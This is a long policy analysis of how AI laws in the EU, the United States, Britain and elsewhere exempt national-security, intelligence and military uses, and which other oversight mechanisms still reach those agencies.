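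Other French programmes do not use the exemption, though they are easily mistaken for ones that do. Since 2016 the authorities have used software from the company Idemia to score air passengers by their routes and payment methods. At the 2024 Olympics they used AI cameras from several firms to detect abnormal behaviour in crowds. Officials justified the cameras on grounds of public security, which the AI Act covers.

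Hungary banned Pride marches in 2025 and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who attended. Rights groups asked the Commission to take Hungary to court for breaching the Act's ban on live scanning. The government had not invoked national security when Prabu and Wisniak wrote in February 2026, and it would have struggled to show that a parade threatened the structures of the state.

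The clearest abuses of the national-security label concern welfare. Serbia, which is not an EU member, cited national security when it refused to let its equality commissioner examine an algorithm that helps decide who receives benefits. Spain gave the same reason for withholding the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. The Spanish group Civio asked for the code in 2018, and Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to provide access in 2025. Both programs predate the AI Act, so neither government was relying on Article 2(3). The two cases show how far officials will stretch the term when nobody stops them, and the Spanish ruling shows that a court can stop them, though slowly.

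Prabu and Wisniak campaign against the exemption and chose their examples accordingly, yet they don't describe a government formally relying on Article 2(3) in any of the four countries. Governments could be using it seldom, or all the time in classified programmes. The Act doesn't require an agency to announce that it considers a system exempt, to record its reasons or to tell a regulator how many such systems it has. Outsiders learn of these systems only when a parliament debates a new power, a document leaks or someone wins a lawsuit.

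## Exemptions in the United States, elsewhere and in proposed laws

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's, so its security bodies need no exemption from one. Its rules for the government's own AI are mostly White House instructions to agencies, and they exclude national security systems, a category of computer system covered by separate instructions. A president can replace those separate instructions by signing new ones, as President Trump did in June 2026.

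### What counts as a national security system

The definition comes from a 2014 law on protecting federal computers from intruders. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*, a system run by the government or a contractor qualifies if its use involves intelligence activities, codes and code-breaking for national security, the command of military forces, or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. It also qualifies if it is critical to a military or intelligence mission, or if the government keeps it classified at all times.

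Congress excluded routine business systems such as payroll, logistics and personnel records, but only from the clause about systems critical to missions, so a payroll program that an agency keeps fully classified still qualifies. The word "involves" is much looser than the EU's "exclusively", and the law does not designate anyone outside the agency to settle doubtful cases.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, borrowed this definition for its general rules on AI, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Agencies must test "high-impact" AI before they use it, assess its effects on privacy and civil rights, and stop using it if they can't manage the risks. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety. These requirements don't apply to AI that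 an agency uses as a component of a national security system.

The intelligence agencies have a wider exemption. They don't have to follow the minimum practices for any of their AI, though OMB encourages them to. Neither they nor the Pentagon has to publish the yearly list of AI uses that other agencies publish, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes national security systems from those agencies' lists. OMB's definition of an agency also excludes government-owned laboratories run by contractors, including those that do defence research, such as the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The rules still cover AI that a contractor uses on behalf of a covered agency.

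Some duties still apply to the Pentagon. A military hospital that used AI to decide which patients a doctor saw first would probably have to follow the minimum practices, because treating patients is not commanding troops. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, OMB's December 2025 rules against ideological bias in language models also exempt national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the rules there where practicable.

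### The nine bans of 2024

President Biden's administration tried to fill this gap in October 2024, when the White House (2024) issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), on using AI for national security. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set the rules. It applied to AI in national security systems and banned nine uses.

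Some of the bans repeated existing law, such as those on unlawfully suppressing speech or disadvantaging people because of their race or religion. Others went further and barred agencies from using AI to guess someone's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an immigrant's status. Agencies also had to keep a human in the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

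High-impact uses, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist or tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, were allowed under conditions. Before using AI for these, an agency had to write down the expected benefits and risks, test the system in a realistic setting and train its operators. Where practicable, someone who had not helped develop the system had to evaluate it. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the AI. Agencies had 180 days, until late April 2025, to adopt these practices.

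The framework relied almost entirely on the agencies to check themselves. The independent evaluator could work for the same agency, and the yearly inventory of high-impact uses went to the president's national security adviser, not to the public. Nobody could sue to enforce the framework. An agency's chief AI officer could waive the minimum practices for a year and renew the waiver. But the officer could not waive the nine bans, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to publish the number of waivers each year. The EU's AI Act requires nothing comparable from an exempt agency.

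### What NSPM-11 requires

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, mainly aims to speed up security agencies' adoption of AI. The agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers" to AI, make the most advanced commercial models widely available to their staff without delay, and buy from several suppliers. They may develop their own AI if no commercial product is suitable. The memorandum also orders a classified annex and a plan for high-security computing centres and a test range.

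The Pentagon had already announced agreements with eight leading AI companies in May, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The intelligence agencies began to reorganise after the memorandum, and ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) reported that the NSA planned a new mission centre for AI. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that his agency could not wait for a risk-free approach.

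NSPM-11 requires rigorous testing for confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. A model could pass on all five and still consistently flag people for surveillance who should not be flagged. The memorandum separately requires AI use to respect the Constitution and privacy law, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for that.

The agencies also design much of their own testing. The NSA's director and the director of national intelligence propose the standard test methods, and White House officials review them. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems were due to issue a new governance policy for national security systems by 3 September. Trump re-established that committee in June, with the NSA's director as national manager for such systems (Edwards 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*). The NSA therefore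 helps to set the rules for systems it uses heavily.

Agencies must ensure, through contract terms or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that their missions depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. The military has good reason to want this, since a targeting system could otherwise stop in the middle of a battle because its supplier changed its mind or a hacker got into the supplier's network. But the rule also means a company can't switch off its product to stop an agency from abusing it, and on a classified network that was one of the few outside checks available.

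Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted inconsistently with the memorandum's policies. Breaking Defense read this as aimed at any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI, and at Anthropic in particular. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, agreed. That is very likely the intention, but the wording doesn't mention limits on use, and the policies cover reliability, security and ideological bias as well as control. An official who disliked a supplier would therefore have several possible grounds for ending its contract.

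An agency head can waive NSPM-11's termination rule for up to a year and must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense noted that this could allow the NSA to keep using Anthropic's Mythos model. These waivers release agencies from a ban on suppliers, while waivers under the 2024 framework released them from safeguards on AI.

**Surveillance.** Security agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The fact sheet described civil liberties as "non-negotiable", according to MeriTalk. The ban on unlawful surveillance forbids only what other laws already forbid, and those laws have gaps. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it bought Americans' phone location data from commercial brokers and did not believe it needed a warrant. If the agency was right,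 it could use AI to trace the movements of everyone in that data without breaking the ban.

Two former officials assessed the memorandum separately for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, and they disagree about little. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum draws a line at unlawful surveillance but doesn't settle who decides where the line is: the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress. He thinks it should be Congress. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, since both make a human chain of command responsible for AI. He worries about whether this White House will accept checks on its own power.

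### Whether the bans survive

The nine bans are no longer government-wide rules. NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". Officials wrote the 2024 framework to fulfil a section of NSM-25, so the phrase almost certainly covers it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, reached the same conclusion in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

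Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, nevertheless counts the memorandum among the signs that the administration has become more careful. Klare is comparing it with Trump's 2025 orders, which aimed mainly to remove rules, and the new demand for testing is more cautious than those orders. But NSPM-11 has fewer and vaguer limits than the 2024 framework.

Losing a ban matters most where no other rule does the same work.

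| Use banned in 2024 | What remained when NSPM-11 took effect |
|---|---|
| Profiling or tracking people solely for exercising their rights | The Constitution; the ban on unlawful surveillance |
| Unlawfully suppressing speech or access to a lawyer | The Constitution; the ban on censorship |
| Unlawfully disadvantaging people by race, sex, religion and similar traits | Existing discrimination law |
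| Inferring emotions without a lawful and justified reason | No government-wide ban |
| Inferring religion, ethnicity, sexuality or politics from biometrics alone | No government-wide ban |
| Estimating civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained overseers | The laws of war; a general duty to test |
| Making the final decision on immigration status | Immigration law, which gives many such decisions to officers and judges |
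| Issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI without a warning | The intelligence agencies' own standards for describing their sources |
| Removing the human from critical steps in nuclear decisions | A statement of policy that Congress put in the defence law for 2025 |

The September policy could restore some of these, because under NSPM-11 its drafters are supposed to stay as close to OMB's civilian rules as they think appropriate. But those rules cover testing and oversight and don't contain the nine bans.

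Individual agencies can also keep their own bans. The Department of Homeland Security has one of the strictest policies, which also covers its intelligence offices and national security systems. Officials may not rely solely on AI for arrests, searches or denials of government benefits. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* reports that the department also kept its ban on improper large-scale monitoring when it revised the policy in September 2026.

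The revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans on certain uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer has to consult colleagues and document the reasons, and a waiver can't override a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy. That last condition has protected much less since June, because the nine bans were government-wide policy until then. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told FedScoop that waivers need no independent review or notice to Congress and have no expiry date.

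The month the policy took effect, the department's immigration enforcement agency, ICE, awarded a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people and flag possible crime and fraud in advance. ICE told FedScoop that it would check any AI in the project against the policy. People outside the department might not learn whether the project had received a waiver.

### How other texts leave security bodies out

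Few governments have copied the American approach of writing separate rules for security AI. Most AI laws instead exclude security agencies, though they do so in different ways.

| Text | What it leaves out | Who decides | What still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | AI used solely for national defence or national security | The government, by presidential decree | The Act itself, once the AI has another use; limited privacy duties |
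| China's interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | AI that nobody offers to the public in mainland China | Regulators, from who can use the service | Data and cybersecurity laws, with separate rules for the military |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed January 2025 | Federal institutions; anything under the direction or control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies | Parliament named them; the cabinet could add others | The Privacy Act |
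| The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI, created August 2025 | The military domain | The General Assembly | Nothing binding on any state |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Lawful federal activity, when developers assess catastrophic risk | The developer first, then the state's attorney general and the courts | The developer's safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections |
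| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Follows California's model | As in California | Similar duties on developers |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Follows California's model | As in California | Similar duties, plus independent audits from 2028 |

South Korea's clause most resembles the EU's exclusion, since its "solely" has the same effect as the EU's "exclusively". South Korea's privacy law also exempts personal data that agencies collect for national-security analysis from most of its rules, but agencies must still process as little of that data as they can.

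The Chinese measures need no military exemption because they apply only to services for the public. A company, institute or army that uses a model only in-house has no duties under them. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, issued the measures with six other civilian bodies. None of the seven has authority over the People's Liberation Army, which answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission. The measures do seem to cover a ministry that offers a chatbot to citizens, which would make them stricter than the Canadian bill on that one point.

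Canada's bill had the widest exemption. The government drafted it for private companies and left out every federal institution that the Privacy Act covers, including the tax office and the army. Another clause excluded products and activities under the direction or control of the defence minister or the intelligence chiefs, which would have exempted their contractors too. The bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

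The UN bodies have no enforcement powers, so the exclusion of military AI limits only what they may discuss. Because civilian intelligence agencies are not military, the panel could arguably study AI surveillance by the police or a domestic spy service. Weapons are discussed separately in long-running talks in Geneva.

California's law requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. As Mayer Brown (2025) explains, the definition excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government. A developer that supplies the Pentagon must still consider whether its model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, but not what the Pentagon might lawfully do with the same model, even if that would kill thousands.

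The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois adds an independent audit of the developer. Its heavier duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations (McDonald Hopkins, *Big tech, meet big oversight*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

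The states could not have gone much further, because under the US Constitution a state can't regulate the federal government without the consent of Congress. California can't order the NSA to file a safety plan, but it can and does regulate the NSA's suppliers.

Where these texts impose duties, nearly all place them on whoever puts AI on the market, and the duties end when a security body uses it for its own purposes. The government that benefits from the exemption usually decides how far it extends and rarely has to disclose using it. The American framework of 2024 was the clearest exception, because it publicly imposed specific bans on security agencies. Homeland Security's policy is another, though it can be waived. The executive branch set both sets of limits on itself, so it could also remove them without asking a legislature.

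### Bills in Congress

Only Congress can bind federal agencies in a way that a president can't undo alone, but the leading attempt at a general AI law in 2026, the Great American AI Act, leaves them almost untouched. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft on 4 June, the day before Trump signed NSPM-11. They argued that his 2 June order, which invites developers to let the government review their models before release, was not enough.

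According to Mondaq (2026), the draft would require frontier developers to disclose information about their models and hire approved outside auditors. It is aimed mainly at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Federal agencies are funded by Congress and have no revenue in the ordinary sense, so an agency that trained a frontier model would probably have no obligations under these provisions.

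The draft would also suspend state laws that specifically regulate AI development for three years, leaving general laws and rules on the use of AI in place. Supporters want one national standard instead of differing state laws. A House Democratic commission on AI said it did not support the draft in its current form, according to Mondaq. The change would make little direct difference to security bodies, since the state laws don't bind them. Their suppliers would answer to federally approved auditors while the state laws on frontier development were suspended.

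In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a company's model by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Having to persuade a judge limits an agency's power to stop a release, but the procedure does not help anyone who wants to stop the agency's own model.

The nuclear weapons laboratories, which could begin training their own models, are an awkward case for any bill built this way. OMB doesn't count them as agencies. The contractors that run them are private organisations, and some handle budgets far above $500 million, so a law about large developers might cover them unintentionally. A state law almost certainly would not, because the Supreme Court held in *Goodyear Atomic v. Miller* (1988) that states can't directly regulate a federally owned facility doing federal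 work, even one run by a contractor, unless Congress clearly allows it. A federal law could include or exclude the laboratories with one line in its definition of a developer.

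## Whether exempt agencies answer to anyone else

Defenders of the exemptions reply that an agency outside AI law is still subject to other law. Its own department gives it orders, auditors inspect it, judges approve some of its surveillance, and the laws of war bind its soldiers. How much these checks restrain an agency's use of AI depends on whether overseers can see the work and whether the officials they oversee can dismiss them.

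### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The US military's main internal rule on AI weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). Deputy defence secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the department revised it in January 2023. It covers weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own once activated. It doesn't ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. What is appropriate varies with the weapon and the situation.

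Senior officials must approve most lethal weapons of this kind twice, before development and again before troops receive them. Some defensive systems, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles while an operator watches, are exempt from these reviews. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military need.

Nobody outside the government knows how many weapons the reviews have stopped. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon said little about them after the 2023 revision. The public therefore can't tell whether the review panel rejects dangerous designs or approves everything. Congress has since required periodic reports on the autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves, so some legislators should know more.

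The directive also concentrates on the drone or missile that delivers the force, a gap that has grown with AI. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that merges sensor data, picks the targets and decides when and what to strike is now just as much a part of the weapon. Software that has in effect made the decision can avoid the senior reviews as long as a person still presses the button.

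President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on security AI ordered an updated directive within 90 days. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask how a hurried rewrite would prevent friendly fire. He also worried that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, and that the ally would then close its bases to American forces.

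The deadline passed on 3 September. In early December the 2023 text was still the latest public version, but the Pentagon may have changed its rules without announcing it. In April it revised its doctrine on choosing targets without publishing the result, and Bloomberg obtained a copy. According to Bloomberg's story, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new chapter on the future predicts AI starting actions while humans monitor it, and the possible adoption of "completely autonomous systems". The chapter also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. That may well be true of current practice, and it doesn't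 contradict the chapter, which is about the future.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the main safeguard into law, where a defence secretary couldn't rewrite it. Its June draft of the 2027 defence bill would require appropriate human judgment in the use of AI weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the draft doesn't say what human judgment would look like. The draft would therefore allow hurried approvals, as the understanding between Trump and Xi does.

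### Auditors and inspectors

The Pentagon also has general principles for "responsible AI", and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has checked how well it follows them. The GAO's review, published in October 2026, included a survey of officials on ten AI projects, some of them weapons. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once troops were using it. The ten projects were a small share of the 378 AI uses the department had counted by February, and some were at an early stage.

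The findings on staff and organisation are firmer because they don't depend on a survey. In 2022 the department set itself 64 tasks for putting the principles into practice, and by April 2026 it had not finished 29 of them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts. A council meant to solve shared problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

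GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* also reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon expanded its definition of responsible AI to include freedom from the suppliers' usage limits that Hegseth wanted out of AI contracts. The office that oversees the Pentagon's AI principles reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025. It now reports to Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, whose job is to get new technology into service.

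The GAO can only make recommendations. The Pentagon agreed to write the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. That was only eight days after the report came out, so the delay proves little. It matters more that officials had said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies.

Inspectors general investigate waste and abuse within their own executive-branch departments. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed explanation the law required. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again. Their offices still function. That December the Pentagon's inspector general reported that Hegseth had put troops at risk by sending details of a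 planned strike through Signal, a commercial messaging app. Publishing such a report takes more courage, though, when an inspector can be dismissed overnight.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes and has access to classified information about them, almost completely stopped working after Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025. Only one member remained, and the board needs three to make decisions. In May 2025 a judge ordered two of the removed members reinstated, but an appeals court suspended the order in July. The board had written the most detailed public accounts of the Section 702 surveillance programme, in 2014 and 2023.

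In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. Congress created the office in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and it reports directly to Congress. Hegseth argued that it duplicated other testing and that the cut would save over $300 million a year, though flaws cost less to fix when testers find them early than when soldiers find them later. The military services still run their own tests, but their people often want the weapon to pass. A GAO report that December made 13 recommendations for better testing, partly to get weapons to troops sooner, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

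Congress can question the agencies directly, in secret if necessary, but it depends on officials to answer. In September 2026 a defence undersecretary gave senators a classified briefing required by law. Kevin Cramer, a Republican, called it "dodge and punt", according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*, though another Republican said it had answered all his questions. The briefing was about general defence strategy. On AI, the annual defence law sets a more specific duty, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), by requiring a Pentagon committee preparing for advanced AI to report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

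### Warrants, foreign surveillance and bought data

Judges have left the best public record of an intelligence agency's mistakes. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government make American companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. Many of those foreigners write to Americans, whose messages then enter the same databases. The secret court that oversees this surveillance approves the general rules once a year but doesn't approve each target.

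In 2021, FBI staff ran up to 3.4 million searches of this material using Americans' names, phone numbers or other identifiers, more than half in one investigation of a cyberattack. A court opinion released in May 2023 revealed more than 278,000 improper searches over several years. Agents had looked up people arrested at racial-justice protests and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

The FBI then made staff opt in to searching this data and required lawyers to approve large batches. Its searches for Americans fell to about 57,000 in 2023 and 5,500 in 2024, and Justice Department audits found that about 98 percent of the searches they examined followed the rules. If that rate held for all searches, the FBI ran roughly 1,100 improper searches in 2023 and 110 in 2024. Oversight uncovered the abuse and greatly reduced it, but slowly, and the court relied on the government's own audits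 to find it.

*AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Patel, 2026) warns that language models could weaken these rules without anyone breaking them. The FBI's limits apply when an agent searches for an American. Suppose an agent instead asks a model to summarise what a foreign suspect's contacts have written about a protest. The agent has typed no American's name, but the answer may be mostly about Americans. An auditor who counts searches by name would miss this request.

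No court supervises agencies' purchases of data. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. Some agencies hold that the ruling doesn't cover records that anyone can buy from a data broker. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap in April 2024, but the Senate did not pass it.

Patel's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* warns that the Pentagon could use commercial language models with this data against Americans. A broker's location file typically has no names, only millions of records that each list a device number, a time and a place. But a phone that spends every night at one address probably belongs to somebody who lives there, and property records can supply a name. The file may also show the phone at a cancer clinic on Tuesdays and a mosque on Fridays, and online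 posts may reveal the owner's politics.

An analyst could always build such a profile of one suspect. A language model can write the code that matches the files, read posts that no database could sort, and summarise the person in a paragraph. If an analyst needs two hours for each profile, a million profiles take about a thousand years of full-time work, while software can produce them in days. It will also get some people wrong, and someone wrongly linked to an extremist group may never learn why an agent is asking questions. In May 2024 the intelligence agencies adopted a common policy with extra safeguards for sensitive bought data, but officials can rewrite it, as they can the weapons directive.

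### The laws of war and the decision in Geneva

International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that these duties are hard to meet with such a weapon because the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

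Military lawyers check new weapons against these laws before troops use them. In a memo of 28 September 2026, Hegseth asked for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days is unlikely to be enough to review software that has to tell an enemy's drone from a news crew's, though it may be enough for a net that catches drones.

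After an attack, the military usually investigates itself. In spring 2026 the Pentagon announced an investigation of a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school next to a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. Outsiders can't tell whether software had any part in such a strike unless the investigators choose to tell them. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that in September Democratic lawmakers asked defence officials whether the rush to adopt AI had led to faulty operations.

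On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines and blinding lasers, gave a group of experts two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, emphasises that the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). Her description is also fair, since the members had talked for more than ten years without agreeing to draft anything.

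The members settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most members wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations, but they can't outvote those two countries because the convention's members decide by consensus.

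The drafters also have to agree on how much control a human must keep. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, compares the British forces' phrase "appropriate human oversight" with "meaningful human control", which 42 states called for in a joint statement in September 2025. Officers and lawyers could read either phrase strictly or loosely. The convention covers only weapons, so even a strict protocol would not apply to an intelligence agency's surveillance.

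### Britain's intelligence agencies

Britain checks its intelligence agencies more closely than the United States does in some respects. An interception warrant signed by a minister normally needs a judge's approval before it takes effect. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads these judges and the inspectors who visit the agencies, and a special tribunal hears complaints from the public. In January 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5, the domestic intelligence service, had held some people's data unlawfully from 2014 to 2019. MI5 had also not told the judges about its problems when it applied for warrants, so they had approved warrants on incomplete information.

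Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, which the London-based campaign group published on 3 November 2026, examined how the agencies use AI and how the law regulates it. Because the agencies disclose so little, its researchers relied on leaked documents, vague procurement notices, policy papers and officials' speeches. They concluded that the agencies probably use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict people's movements and identify targets, with few guardrails. They also noted that the government had promised its National Security Strategic Investment Fund another £330 million over four years, partly for technology with both civilian and security uses. Evidence like this can show what the agencies buy and what their chiefs want known, but not whether they use the tools lawfully. The group suspects that most other countries' agencies operate in the same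 way, but has not established this.

Its finding that the agencies are exempt from many rules is easier to check, because several of the exemptions are in public statutes.

| Law | What it spares the agencies | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of Information Act 2000 | Answering requests from the public | Questions from Parliament's intelligence committee |
| Data Protection Act 2018 | The general data rules, and, where national security requires it, most of the separate rules for the agencies, including limits on automated decisions | A duty to process data lawfully; a right to appeal to a tribunal against a minister's certificate |
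| Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 | A minister's warrant for large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy | A judge's approval of each category of dataset |

*Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023) had endorsed the lighter regime for datasets, with conditions. The agencies had complained that the old rules slowed work such as training machine-learning models on public material. Their complaint is reasonable for a collection of news articles, but less so for data that seem harmless individually and reveal a great deal once a model combines them.

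In June 2025 rights groups warned in Statewatch's *UK undermining data protection rights and putting EU agreements at risk* that a data bill then before Parliament would give government and law enforcement broad exemptions. The bill became law that month, and ministers can now let police forces work with the agencies under the agencies' data rules.

The agencies describe their use of AI in more modest terms. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, wrote that they used it for summarising, generating ideas and finding key information "in a sea of data". They were also training it to attack their own operations to test whether those would stay secret. In a 2021 paper on AI ethics, GCHQ, which intercepts communications, promised fairness and accountability. These accounts are compatible with Privacy International's, because software that finds key information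 in large amounts of data can also be used to find people.

Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* reports that Sir Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, warned in 2025 that AI could broaden the scope of surveillance and raise new questions about proportionality, or whether an intrusion is justified by what it achieves. A study presented at the event where he spoke found that most people support the agencies' use of personal data for operations but are wary of sharing it with political parties or companies.

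The judges' main difficulty is that a warrant usually authorises collecting data, while much of the intrusion now happens during analysis. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) examined this problem for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research. A program that discards a million irrelevant messages may intrude less than an officer who reads a thousand. But the same program can infer things about people that no officer would have noticed. A judge who approves only the collection won't know how intrusive the analysis will be.

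### Supervision without publication

Several countries have found ways to supervise secret work without publishing it, though few of them have applied these methods to AI.

One option is to give the regulator a security clearance. New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security can enter the agencies and see their files, and proposed a review of their AI tools in the office's 2023/24 work programme. A research paper by the office collected AI rules from around the world as a basis for that work. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency can follow a case across every federal department, which helps when one department collects data and another analyses it. Both bodies mostly make recommendations. An AI regulator with clearance would also need the power to halt a system and engineers who could test one. Leveson's office, the New Zealand inspectorate and the GAO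 have only parts of that combination.

A government could also require agencies to list their high-risk AI systems in a secret register and publish only totals. The American surveillance figures show that this can work, since Congress can see from the figure of 5,500 that the FBI has changed its behaviour, without the figure being useful to a spy. The EU has a non-public register for police and border AI, but it doesn't include exempt security systems. The American framework of 2024, now rescinded, had a similar list, with published counts of waivers. A useful summary would also include how many systems failed their tests and how many an agency withdrew.

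Judges can review surveillance software as well as warrants. France comes closest to having them do so. Before its intelligence services run an algorithm on network data, an independent commission gives an opinion on it, and if the prime minister overrides the commission, the highest administrative court must decide. Since 2022, a German council of former federal judges has had to approve much of the foreign intelligence service's bulk surveillance in advance, and its decisions are binding. The United States instead lets people from approved countries complain about surveillance to a special review court inside the executive branch. The Department of Justice examined Britain's surveillance laws when deciding whether to let Britons use this process. People who complain never learn whether the agencies were spying on them, and complaints can't reveal a program nobody knows about.

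Governments could narrow the definitions of their exemptions by changing the law, without creating a new institution. The EU and South Korea already limit their exemptions to AI used exclusively for security. In the United States, Congress could replace "involves intelligence activities" with a test of whether disclosure would cause specific harm, and require agencies to justify each exemption in writing to someone with a security clearance. The definition of a weapon needs to be wider. CSIS proposes treating targeting software as part of the weapon, which would bring that software into the Pentagon's senior reviews. Neither change would require an agency to publish anything about how its systems work.

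## How the United States has used its power over AI companies

The US government has much more power over its AI suppliers than outside inspectors have over its security agencies. In 2026 it arranged to examine frontier models before release and imposed export controls on two lines of Anthropic's models. It also barred the company from military work after a contract dispute. Each step had a security rationale, but officials' criteria were secret, missing or open to very broad interpretation, so other companies could not tell what would bring the same treatment.

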